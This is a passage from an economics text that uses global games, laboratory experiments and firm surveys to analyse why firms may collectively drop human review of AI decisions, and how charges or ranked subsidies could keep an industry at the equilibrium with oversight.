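Proposition 5 makes no prediction within the range. The theory of global games often can make one, because it drops the assumption that firms know one another's payoffs exactly. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used them in 1998 to study currency attacks. Morris and Shin explain in *Global Games* that when each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs, games with strategic complements often have only one equilibrium. Players can find it by repeatedly ruling out choices that could not be best.

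The nine-firm example shows how. Let each firm's gain from automating be

*n* − 3 + *t*,

where *n* is the number of automated rivals and *t* measures how profitable AI is. In the original example *t* is zero and everybody knows it. Now suppose that *t* could be anything over a wide range, and that each firm has its own estimate, with an independent error of up to half a unit either way.

A firm whose estimate is above 3 automates even if no rival does. A firm whose estimate is exactly 3 expects at least four of its eight rivals to automate, because each rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. Its expected gain is then at least 4 − 3 + 3 = 4, so it automates too.

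A firm with a slightly lower estimate reaches the same conclusion. If the errors are spread evenly, every firm with an estimate above 2.39 automates. Each firm can work out that the others will do this, which lowers the cutoff again, to 1.91, then 1.52. A firm whose estimate equals the cutoff *k* expects four automated rivals and a gain of at least *k* + 1, so the cutoff keeps falling toward −1.

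The same argument works from the other end. A firm with an estimate below −5 keeps its reviewers even if all eight rivals automate. A firm at −5 expects at most four rivals to automate, so it keeps its reviewers too. This border rises until it meets the first one at −1. Firms automate above that point and keep oversight below it, with no middle range left in which expectations could support either choice. If the true value of *t* is zero, all nine estimates are above −1, so all nine firms automate.

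### Risk dominance

A firm at the cutoff has no idea how its estimate ranks among the nine. It is equally likely to have the highest, the lowest or any in between, so every number of automated rivals from zero to eight is equally likely. This remains true as the errors shrink towards nothing, which gives a simple rule for the original game. Average the gain from automating over all values of *n*:

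(−3 − 2 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/9 = +1.

The average is positive, so automation is risk-dominant, and the rule selects it even though every firm earns more if all keep oversight.

The calculation depends on what a firm loses by choosing differently from its rivals, not on profits in the two equilibria. A firm that automates alone loses 3, while a firm that alone keeps its reviewers loses 5, so keeping reviewers is the riskier choice. When each rival that automates adds the same amount to the gain from automating, as here, the rule selects automation whenever the tipping threshold is below half of a firm's rivals. The threshold in this example is 37.5%, so the rule selects automation.

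The selected equilibrium can therefore change while both equilibria still exist. A penalty of just over 1 for automating would make the average gain negative, so the rule would select oversight, but eliminating the automated equilibrium takes a penalty of more than 5. The smaller penalty works only if firms are uncertain in the way the theory assumes. If they know their payoffs exactly and have all automated, they would keep automating despite the smaller penalty.

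### Shocks over time

The same kind of reasoning works if firms agree about today's payoffs but not about future ones, because payoffs keep changing. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) simplifies Matsuyama's model and adds such changes. People work either in cottage production or in manufacturing, which becomes more productive as more people join it. They can switch only at random times. A condition such as the price of oil changes continuously and unpredictably, and very high oil prices make cottage production the better choice whatever others do.

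Suppose this happens at $1,000 a barrel. If the price were fixed at $999, everyone could stay in manufacturing. But if the price moves, it may well pass $1,000 before a worker's next chance to switch, drawing others into cottage production. A worker who can switch at $999 therefore does so now. Knowing this, a worker at $998 switches too, and the same reasoning extends to lower prices. A matching argument works upwards from very low prices, where manufacturing is the better choice.

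Frankel and Pauzner prove that the two arguments together cover every case, so each path of the oil price allows only one path for the economy, even if the shocks are tiny. History still matters at moderate prices, where people join whichever sector is large enough, but expectations can no longer be self-fulfilling.

In the regional model without shocks, any starting share of teams between 14% and 94% could lead to either outcome. With small shocks to profits, their formula replaces this range with a single threshold of about 71%. Firms keep or rebuild their teams when the share is above this threshold and automate when it is below. A region with 60% of its teams left therefore automates, although a firm comparing current profits would keep its team.

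When firms can reorganise more often, the starting point matters less. If they could reorganise once a year on average, the border would reach 100%. In the limit of very frequent chances to reorganise, firms follow the same rule as in the nine-firm game and choose the option that would have the higher average payoff if every share of teams from zero to one were equally likely. If the gain rises linearly, they automate when the threshold *x*\* is above one half. Here it is 0.524, just above one half, so they automate.

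Banerjee and Wang turn this into a third cutoff for *d*, the share of a team that AI can replace:

*d*ᵣ = *κq*/(1 + *κμ*/2),

where, as before, *κ* is a team's margin advantage, *q* the sales-to-payroll ratio and *μ* the share of income spent locally. In the worked example it is about 0.698, between the cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.75 within which both equilibria exist.

Better AI can cross this line long before it eliminates the equilibrium with teams. Suppose AI can replace 69% of a team, so that the rule selects teams. If unattended AI then improves slightly, so that automated firms keep 50.5% of their revenue after AI fees instead of 50%, the line falls to 68.7% and the rule selects automation. The equilibrium with teams would still exist, and firms would still earn more in it. It would disappear only if automated firms kept 52.4% of their revenue.

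The case with very frequent chances to switch fits a lender adjusting the confidence level at which an AI system passes a case to an officer, since the lender can do this every week. It fits decisions about staff less well, because a lender cannot close and reopen a credit department every week and the result assumes that switching is free. The version with slow adjustment, where history still affects the outcome, is more realistic for those decisions.

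### When several equilibria return

Private estimates produce a single cutoff only if firms rely on them enough. If all firms also see an accurate public estimate, each can predict what the others believe, and they can again coordinate on either outcome.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* (2016) gives the condition for a game with two players in which one player's gain from acting rises by 1 if the other acts. Let *σ* be the typical error of a private estimate, *τ* the typical error of the public one, and *r* = *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) the weight a player gives to the private estimate (here *r* is not the discount rate). If the errors follow bell curves, there is only one equilibrium, whatever value the public estimate takes, if

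*σ*² < 2*πτ*⁴(1 + *r*).

The condition also applies to the nine firms if the errors are first divided by eight, because each firm's gain rises by eight as the number of automated rivals goes from zero to eight. If the public estimate of *t* has a typical error of 1, firms' own estimates need a typical error below about 0.43 for there to be a single equilibrium. If the public error halves to 0.5, that limit falls to about 0.11. Multiple equilibria therefore return quickly as public information improves.

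Improving firms' own information just as fast might not help, as George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006. Investors trade on what they know privately, so a market price combines their knowledge and shows it to everyone. More accurate private information therefore makes the price more accurate too, and multiple equilibria can return when private information is very good. The share prices of banks that have automated lending could have this effect.

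The argument also requires that some firms think AI might be profitable enough to make automating best even if no rival did. If *t* could never exceed 3, the elimination from above would never begin, and all nine firms keeping oversight would remain an equilibrium at *t* = 0. The lower starting point, where oversight is best whatever others do, isn't needed to show that firms automate at *t* = 0, but is needed for a single prediction at every value of *t*.

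In Frankel and Pauzner's version, the changing condition must also be able to reach both extremes, its current value must help predict its future value, and it must change often. If shocks are rare, everyone may have moved away from the border before one arrives. Frankel and Pauzner add that people must make complicated calculations, trust others to do the same, and agree on details such as how the shocks behave.

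In the nine-firm example, with errors of up to half a unit, a firm whose estimate is zero needs eleven rounds of elimination to conclude that it should automate. Smaller errors require more rounds. Firms could also reach the cutoff by trial and error, but their path might then depend on where they start.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers set the payoffs and see which equilibrium people reach. One of the best-known is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. A student's pay in dollars for the round was

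0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. Every effort level was an equilibrium if everybody chose it, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the large groups quickly fell to the worst equilibrium, with 72% of students at the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84% of students immediately chose the highest effort, and 96% did by the fifth round. Once the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds.

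After the cost returned, everyone choosing 7 was still an equilibrium, so no student could gain by being the first to switch. The students had just seen nearly everyone choose 7, yet they did not stay there. An industry that restored oversight because of a temporary subsidy could likewise abandon it once the subsidy ended, if firms doubted that all the others would keep it.

Pairs of students did much better and usually reached the highest effort. The risk-dominance rule, applied only to the choice between 7 and 1, helps explain the difference. If a student in a group of 15 thinks every number of others choosing 7, from none to all 14, is equally likely, the chance that all 14 do is one in 15. Choosing 7 is then worth about $0.18 on average, compared with a certain $0.70 for choosing 1. In a pair, the chance that the other student chooses 7 is one in two, and both choices are worth $0.70.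 But the game is harsher than most industries because a single low effort spoils the result for the whole group. In the nine-firm example, by contrast, oversight remains a best response until more than three rivals have automated.

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) studies a game in which a risky choice can pay off even if some players don't make it. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. In each situation, a student chose between a safe payoff and a risky option worth *Y*, a random number from 10 to 90. The risky option paid only if enough of the 15 students chose it, and the required number fell as *Y* rose. In most sessions, it was 10 students if *Y* was 40 and 5 if *Y* was 60. Some sessions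 told everyone the exact value of *Y*. In the others, each student saw a private number within 10 of it.

Students almost always took the risky option above some value of *Y* and the safe one below it. The table compares the average value at which the risky option began to succeed with what different theories predict, for the sessions with the requirement just described:

| | Safe payoff of 20 | Safe payoff of 50 |
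|---|---|---|
| *Predicted* | | |
| Best outcome for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Every number of other risk-takers equally likely | 44 | 64 |
| Single equilibrium with private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Each student takes no chances | 76 | 76 |
| *Observed* | | |
| Public information | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Private information | 44.2 | 54.7 |

The equal-likelihood rule closely predicted students' behaviour with the lower safe payoff, but with the higher one they took the risky option at values of *Y* about ten points lower than predicted, and came close to the best outcome for the group. The rule predicted the direction in which behaviour changed better than the exact point at which students switched. Heinemann and colleagues also calculated risk dominance as John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten originally defined it, which differs slightly from the equal-likelihood rule when there are more than two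 players. With the higher safe payoff, it predicted a switch at 67.4, which was even further from what students did.

Behaviour was no less predictable with public information than with private information, even though public information could reduce predictability by restoring multiple equilibria. In 24 of 26 cases with public information, a clear threshold separated the values at which the risky option failed from those at which it succeeded. This happened in only 9 of 24 cases with private information, partly because the private numbers were themselves random. Public information also lowered the value at which the risky option succeeded by about 2.5 points, so groups coordinated on that option slightly more often.

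Past experience also affected choices. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had started with the higher safe payoff took the risky option about five points earlier. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these students had learned to trust the group, because success in the first stage had required fewer people.

For the nine firms, keeping reviewers resembles the risky option in these experiments, since it pays best only if enough rivals do the same. The German and Spanish students' behaviour suggests that firms might keep oversight in some cases where risk dominance selects automation. That would still be a risk, as *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009) found that the global-game rule was good advice given how people actually chose. The students had no team to dismiss and did not start in an industry with oversight, so the experiments tested the choice between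 equilibria more directly than the move from one to the other.

### Predictions that automation is inevitable

A public prediction that all banks will soon drop human review may contain information about AI, and it may also change what each bank expects the others to do.

The second effect can be much larger than the first. Suppose the nine firms' own estimates of *t* have a typical error of 1 and a published forecast has a typical error of 2, so each firm gives its own estimate 80% of the weight and the forecast 20%. A firm automates if its own estimate is above a cutoff. If the forecast rises from −1 to 0, a firm raises its view of AI's profitability by only 0.2. If a firm at the cutoff still expected four rivals to automate, the cutoff would fall from −1 to −1.25. But each firm knows that its rivals have also seen the forecast and are now more likely to automate. Once all of them take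 this into account, the cutoff falls to about −2.9, a change nearly eight times as large.

A prediction that contains no information has no effect in Frankel and Pauzner's model with shocks, because payoffs and the current state fully determine what people do. In Banerjee and Wang's model without shocks, such a prediction can decide the outcome whenever the share of teams is between 14% and 94%, provided that firms believe other firms believe it. A confident prediction of recovery would be equally self-fulfilling in that range. Outside it, neither prediction has any effect.

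A correct prediction that automation would spread is weak evidence that it was inevitable. A bank can use its own files to test a forecast about payoffs, such as "AI will soon review loans more accurately than officers at a tenth of the cost." But "Every bank will have dropped its officers by 2030" is a forecast about what banks will choose. In a coordination game, it may come true only because banks believed it, and companies that sell AI to banks have an obvious interest in making such forecasts.

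## What experiments show about firms' responses to rivals

Rival firms often adopt AI at about the same time, but this is weak evidence that they respond to one another. Rivals share suppliers, customers, regulators and labour markets, and a change in any of these can lead them all to adopt together. Suppose a supplier launches cheap credit-scoring software in one country and not in its neighbour. Two years later, eight of ten lenders in the first country have automated, against two of ten in the second. Across the two countries, lenders with many automated rivals are much more likely to have automated too, even if no lender looked at what the others were doing.

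One way to measure how a firm responds to its rivals is to find an outside event that changes what the rivals do without affecting the firm directly. Lin did this in a 2023 study of American hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as using spillovers between the markets in which a hospital chain operates. A chain that introduces electronic records in one city has a reason to introduce them at its hospitals elsewhere. If it does so in a second city, an independent hospital there has a rival that adopted partly because of events in the first, and researchers can check whether the independent hospital adopts them too. The method works only if those events affect the independent hospital solely through its rival. A price cut on records systems in both cities would make the comparison invalid.

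A researcher can also run an experiment, by changing what some randomly chosen firms believe about their rivals.

### Italian firms and their competitors' robots

Every year, the Bank of Italy surveys non-financial firms with at least 20 employees. In the 2025 round, Cullen and colleagues asked roughly 3,080 firms to guess what share of similar companies used AI or robots. They then told a random half of the firms the actual share for their sector and size, based on the previous year's survey. This share ranged from 13% for larger hotels and restaurants to 61% for larger firms in miscellaneous manufacturing. Finally, they asked all the firms what share of competitors they expected to use these technologies by 2027, and whether they planned to use each technology themselves.

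Almost every firm had guessed too low, by about 25 percentage points on average. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could be as large as five to seven points.

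These figures measure the effect of receiving information. To estimate the effect of the expectation itself, the researchers used differences in how wrong firms had been. For each point by which a firm had underestimated its competitors' adoption, the information raised its expectation by about 0.34 points and its chance of planning to use robots by about 0.24 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly 0.7, in line with the researchers' estimate that a one-point rise in expected adoption by competitors raises planned robot adoption by 0.704 points.

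A flaw in the survey let most respondents go back and correct their first guess after seeing the true figure, and some did. Cullen and colleagues therefore used the firms that had received no information to predict each firm's original guess from traits such as its exports and current technology. This made the estimates noisier. Respondents may also have reported plans to use robots because they thought the researchers expected it, but in that case their reported plans for AI should have risen too.

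Correlations in the same data can be misleading. Among firms that received no information, those that expected more competitors to adopt were more likely to plan to use robots and each kind of AI. But the experiment found a causal effect only for robots. The correlation for AI could come from conditions that competitors share, or from managers who assume that others think as they do.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms respond more to robots than to AI because robots are an established technology that competitors use extensively, whereas most AI users are still experimenting. If so, the response to AI could grow as the technology matures.

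### AI investment in twelve countries

A later European experiment did find that firms respond to information about similar firms' investment in AI. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,316 non-financial firms in twelve EU countries, using a late-2025 survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy together. A random half of the firms were then told both true figures.

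Firms had underestimated AI investment by 14 percentage points at home and 7 percentage points in the three large economies. The information raised the share of domestic peers that firms expected to invest in AI over the next year from 23.6% to 27.9%, and the share of foreign peers from 28.2% to 31.5%. Firms that received the information planned to put 10.13% of their own investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for firms that did not.

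The informed firms received both figures, so the researchers separated the two effects by comparing firms that had mainly misjudged their own country with firms that had mainly misjudged the others. Firms responded to news about domestic peers. A one-point rise in the share of domestic peers expected to invest raised a firm's planned AI share of investment by 0.570 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.224, which was not statistically different from zero.

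In the European Central Bank's edition of the paper, Baumann and colleagues conclude that gaps in AI adoption between countries are likely to be self-reinforcing. This can happen with a single equilibrium, because complementarity magnifies the effect of any difference in conditions. Such a gap would close if conditions in the two countries became the same, but with two equilibria it could persist.

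Both experiments defined competitors loosely. The European survey divided firms into four sectors and two size classes, so a law firm and a hotel with the same number of staff could count as peers. Some of the shares it reported to firms came from very few answers, in one case only three. The Italian survey used eleven sectors, which were narrower but still broad. Firms could respond more strongly to their real rivals than either study found. Neither survey included banks.

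### What the measured slopes can and cannot show

The table gives the main estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors:

| A one-point rise in the share of | Changes | By (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian competitors expected to use AI or robots | A firm's chance of planning to use robots | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| The same | Its chance of planning to use predictive AI | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
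| The same | Its chance of planning to use generative AI | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |
| Domestic peers expected to invest in AI | The share of a firm's investment going to AI | 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| The same | Its chance of planning any AI investment | 0.54 | −0.22 to 1.31 |
| Foreign peers expected to invest in AI | The share of a firm's investment going to AI | −0.22 | −0.53 to 0.09 |

If every firm had a reaction slope of 0.704 at every level of adoption, firms' responses to one another would multiply the effect of a shock by 1/(1 − 0.704), or about 3.4. A subsidy that directly led 5% of firms to adopt would lead about 17% to adopt in total. There would be only one equilibrium, because the slope would never reach one. But the range for robots includes one, so the data do not rule out an average slope that high.

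The Italian estimate is also not quite a reaction slope, because the expectation covers competitors' use of AI and robots together, while the response covers only robots. If competitors' expected use of robots rose by half a point for each one-point rise in the combined figure, and firms responded only to competitors' robots, the slope for robots would be 1.4. Nobody asked firms about competitors' robots separately, so the right conversion is unknown.

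The European estimate has a larger mismatch. It relates a share of firms to a share of a firm's investment, so 0.570 is not the kind of slope used to analyze equilibria. Baumann and colleagues report that it corresponds to an elasticity of 1.6, so a 10% rise in the expected share of domestic peers investing in AI raises the share of investment a firm plans for AI by 16%. If firms assume that peers' average AI spending rises in proportion to the number of peers investing, and that this average equals their own spending, the slope would be 1.6, steep enough to make the starting point unstable. Measuring both sides as a choice between investing and not investing gives a slope of 0.54, with a range that includes both zero and one. The experiment is therefore compatible with either modest amplification or tipping, depending on the conversion.

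Even a precise average could miss a steep stretch in the response. In the two invented industries below, the share of firms that automate rises by the same 70 points as the expected share of automated rivals goes from zero to 100%:

| Expected share of automated rivals | Firms that automate, even response | Firms that automate, uneven response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 29% | 15% |
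| 40% | 43% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 57% | 85% |
| 80% | 71% | 85% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% |

The average slope is 0.7 in both industries. The industry with the even response has one equilibrium, at 50%. The other has two stable equilibria, at 15% and 85%, with a tipping threshold of 50% between them. In the second industry, an experiment that moved firms' expectations from 19% to 27%, as the Italian one did on average, would show no response, while one that moved them from 45% to 55% would show a slope of 3.5.

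Neither team was looking for such a stretch. Both fitted straight lines, and Baumann and colleagues based their design on a model whose assumptions guarantee a single equilibrium. The two teams' results are good evidence that some firms follow others, but provide little evidence about whether an industry can tip.

Firms' plans also suggest that many would adopt AI even if few of their rivals did. Among Italian firms that received no information, about 52% planned to use generative AI, although the group expected on average that only 19% of competitors would adopt AI or robots. Even if all the firms without such plans expected no competitors to adopt, those with plans would have expected only about 37% to do so on average. In the European survey, about three quarters of the firms that received no information planned to invest in AI, but on average they expected fewer than a quarter of domestic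 peers to invest. For these firms, either AI is profitable whatever others do or the tipping threshold is low. The same firms might be much less willing to be among the first to drop human review.

If lenders underestimate their rivals' automation as badly as these firms did, the industry could pass its tipping threshold without their noticing. Suppose the threshold is 37.5% and 45% of lenders have automated, but those still using credit officers believe the figure is 25%. They would keep their officers until someone published the true figure, and would then automate.

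### Competition or learning

When a firm hears that half its competitors use robots, it may fear losing customers to those competitors, or it may conclude that robots work. The two reactions look the same in a survey but have different consequences.

Suppose a lender gains 5 by automating if AI is good at judging credit and loses 5 if it isn't, whatever its rivals do. It thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is good, so its expected gain from automating is −1 and it keeps its loan officers. When it learns that most rivals have automated, it raises the chance to 70%, which makes the expected gain 2, and it automates. This would show up in a survey as a strong response to rivals. But once the lender has found out for itself that AI is good, it would stay automated even if a regulator made all its rivals bring back their loan officers. Its gain depends only on how good AI is, so there is no second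 equilibrium. Learning from rivals can still lead a whole industry to the wrong choice if each firm mistakes the others' imitation for independent evidence.

Both studies looked for signs of competition by comparing firms in more and less concentrated markets. If fear of rivals drove the response, it should be stronger in less concentrated markets, where more firms compete. The Italian study found the opposite for robots, with a response of 0.73 in more concentrated sectors and 0.57 in less concentrated ones, but the difference is well within the margin of error. In the European study, the response to domestic peers was stronger in less concentrated markets, at 0.80 compared with 0.42 in more concentrated ones. However, the 0.80 estimate is unreliable because the information did too little to separate those firms' beliefs about domestic and foreign peers.

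In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) randomly gave German firms information about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. Firms that already used AI cut their prices after learning about competitors' adoption, which suggests they saw it as a threat. Firms that did not yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business. Their optimism fits learning from the information better than fear of competitors, since firms worried about falling behind should have become more pessimistic.

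Adoption is a strategic complement if the price cuts hurt firms without AI more than firms with it, but we can't tell this from the price cuts alone. Pricing software, by contrast, seems to have weakened competition among German petrol stations, where margins rose when all local rivals adopted it.

### From plans to actions

The Italian and European results concern what firms said they would do, and a manager who plans to buy robots may later find that they cost too much or that the bank won't lend the money. Menkhoff tracked the German firms and found that those whose beliefs about AI had become more favourable were more likely to have adopted it a year later, provided that the person who answered the survey had a lot of say in the firm's decisions. Information can therefore change what firms do as well as what they say they will do. But these were beliefs about how productive AI is, so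 the result does not establish that expectations about rivals have the same lasting effect.

The trial registration for the Italian study, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, provides for a second survey of some of the firms after a year. Comparing those that received the information with those that did not would show whether it changed their actual use of AI.

Firms may also adopt AI without cutting staff. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They gave some of them expert estimates of how much of the profession's work machines could do, including 100% of a tax clerk's core tasks and 62% of a tax adviser's. The estimates did not cover rivals' behaviour. Advisers who received them expected higher revenue and profits, and reported more interest in adopting AI and training their staff. They did not change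 their plans to hire or dismiss people, and their job advertisements did not change either. Evidence that firms adopt AI because their rivals have would therefore not show that they also remove the people able to check it.

### A race between pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed choices with real consequences for the players, though in an artificial setting. They paired participants online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one moved it forward one and a half. The choices also earned points:

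| The player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |
| *Gain from playing unsafe* | *+1.4* | *+1.4* |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

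The points from each round give a player no extra reason to be unsafe when the rival is unsafe, but the prize can. A player needs only one unsafe round to beat a rival who is always safe, but has to be unsafe in every round just to tie with a rival who is always unsafe.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns among the 338 players, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one of their models, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice. In the form of analysis they had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual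 threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In most of the models, a player's position in the race had no statistically clear effect. The effect barely reached significance in one model (p = 0.048), and only for pairs in which both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect in that model was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns are associations and do not show that one round's choice caused the next.

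Players may have copied unsafe choices to keep up in the race for the prize. They may also have been retaliating, as people often do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where choices within a round are not complements. Copying alone is therefore not enough to identify which kind of game people are in.

### Whether firms drop human review because rivals do

None of these studies measures whether firms cut human review because their rivals did. The surveys cover only AI use and investment. The race experiment is about safety in developing a technology, and its players had no staff to dismiss.

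To answer the question, a study would have to measure oversight directly. For small consumer loans, for example, researchers could record the share of decisions that an officer could stop before they took effect, the time spent on each file, and how many planted errors officers caught. They would ask each lender to estimate the share of such loans that its rivals' officers reviewed, so that the cause and the response were in the same units. They would then give the true figure to a random half of the lenders.

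The researchers could also separate competition from learning by giving a random half of each group reliable figures on losses from reviewed and unreviewed loans. Lenders with these figures would learn less about AI from their rivals' choices. If they still responded strongly to those choices, the more likely explanation would be competition, fear of blame or another lasting complementarity.

A single average slope is not enough to find a tipping threshold. The researchers could ask each lender how much review it would keep if none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its rivals had dropped review. Lenders may not do what they say they would, so the researchers would have to check the pattern against the lenders' decision records a year later.

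An experiment on lenders in a single country would probably be too small to distinguish a slope of zero from a slope of one. The Italian experiment had about 3,000 firms, and the range around its estimate of 0.704 still included one. With the same design and estimate, it would take roughly 5,300 firms to exclude one. With 196 firms, the number that answered the Bank of England's survey on AI, the range would extend about 1.6 either side of the estimate. An experiment on lenders could also do harm, since those that learned how many rivals had dropped review might drop it too.

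A change in regulation might give better evidence. Suppose a new rule required only large banks to keep human review of small loans. Researchers could compare small banks whose main rivals were large with small banks whose rivals were mostly small. If the two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, and the first group then kept more of its reviewers than the second, that would be strong evidence of strategic complements. The comparison would measure the combined effect of every channel, including wages. If large banks competed to hire loan officers and raised their wages, that would push the exempt banks towards automation.

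## Ways to keep an industry at the equilibrium with oversight

In the nine-firm game, each firm earns 10 a year if all keep human oversight and 3 if all have automated. But once all have automated, a firm loses 5 if it is the only one to bring back its reviewers. A policy to restore oversight must either cover that loss or convince firms that others will bring back reviewers too. Protecting oversight where it still exists is easier, because a firm loses 3 if it is the only one to automate.

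### Charges and flat subsidies

A yearly charge on automated firms reduces their gain from automating by the amount of the charge:

| Yearly charge | Stable equilibria | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both | Automation |
| Between 1 and 5 | Both | Oversight |
| Above 5 | Oversight only | Oversight |

Only a charge above 5 is sure to bring reviewers back, because the risk-dominance rule applies only if firms have slightly different private estimates of AI's profitability. Once all nine firms have reviewers again, nobody pays the charge and the authorities could lift it. If firms do have such private estimates, however, the authorities would have to keep a charge of just over 1, because without it firms would automate again under the rule.

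A subsidy of just over 5 for each firm with reviewers changes incentives as much as the larger charge does, but it costs the public just over 45 a year while it lasts.

### Offers made in order

A regulator can pay far less by ranking the firms. It offers each one enough to keep oversight even if only the firms ahead of it do the same:

| Place in the ranking | Rivals that may stay automated | Payment needed (just over) |
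|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 2 or fewer | Nothing |

The total is just over 15. Firm 1 accepts its offer regardless of what the others do. Firm 2 can work this out, so it expects at most seven automated rivals and accepts 4, and so on down the list. The firms can decide at the same time, as long as they all know every offer. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) found in *Private contracting with externalities* that this strategy cannot work with secret offers if a firm that receives an unexpected offer assumes the others' offers have not changed.

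In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) analyzed contracts between one principal and many agents when the principal cannot choose which equilibrium the agents will play. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, sets out the main result for strategic complements. If each payment depends only on what its recipient does, every payment scheme based on a ranking of the agents leaves a single equilibrium, and any other scheme that does so costs at least as much as some ranked scheme. Identical agents must therefore receive different amounts. According to Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, Eyal Winter had a similar result in 2004 for workers on a joint project.

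The regulator could reduce the cost further by charging the last three banks in the ranking. They would have at most two, one and no automated rivals, so they would keep oversight even if they were charged almost 1, 2 and 3 respectively for doing so. These charges would bring the net cost down to about 9, but a regulator would struggle to justify paying one bank 5 and charging an identical bank 3 for the same conduct. Assigning places in the ranking by lottery would at least give each bank the same chance of each place.

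### Whom to pay

Because real firms differ, the order in which the regulator pays them affects the total cost. In the earlier example, a big bank's automation adds 3.5 to each small lender's gain, while each small lender's automation adds 1. If all nine have automated and the regulator pays the big bank first, the total is again just over 15. If it leaves the big bank until last, it has to pay all eight small lenders, with payments falling from 7.5 to 0.5, for a total of 32.

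In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) consider a policymaker who cannot afford to make the desired choice dominant for anyone. They recommend subsidizing those whose choices affect others most and who are least affected by others' choices. Similarly, shopping malls often give large rent discounts to department stores, which bring customers to the smaller shops but depend little on the customers those shops attract.

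A smaller subsidy can be enough if it goes to the lender less affected by the other's choice. Suppose that restoring review costs each of two lenders 6, and that it brings one a benefit of 8 and the other a benefit of 12, but only if both restore it. The lender with the smaller benefit must be at least 75% sure that the other will restore review before it does so itself, and the lender with the larger benefit must be at least 50% sure. Risk dominance selects review by both if these percentages add up to no more than 100. A subsidy of 2 to the first lender reduces its cost to 4 and the confidence it needs to 50%, which brings the total to 100. Subsidising the other lender instead would take 3, and making review a dominant strategy for either lender would take 6.

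Heijmans also relies on slightly different private estimates, but recommends partial subsidies for everyone, equal for identical players. For the nine firms, this means just over 1 each, or about 9 in total. Each subsidy encourages its recipient to keep oversight. It also encourages the other firms, because they expect the recipient to be more likely to keep oversight, but only if the offers are public.

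*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) tested whether subsidising a few players can help a group coordinate. The experiment put 288 people into groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, players could pay 32 tokens to remove their own 40% risk of triggering a 100-token loss, which had a 20% chance of spreading to each of the other players. In some groups, a subsidy cut the price to 10 tokens for two players, which made protection their best choice whatever the others did. Two protected players were too few to make protection the best choice for the other four, but the subsidised groups still usually coordinated better.

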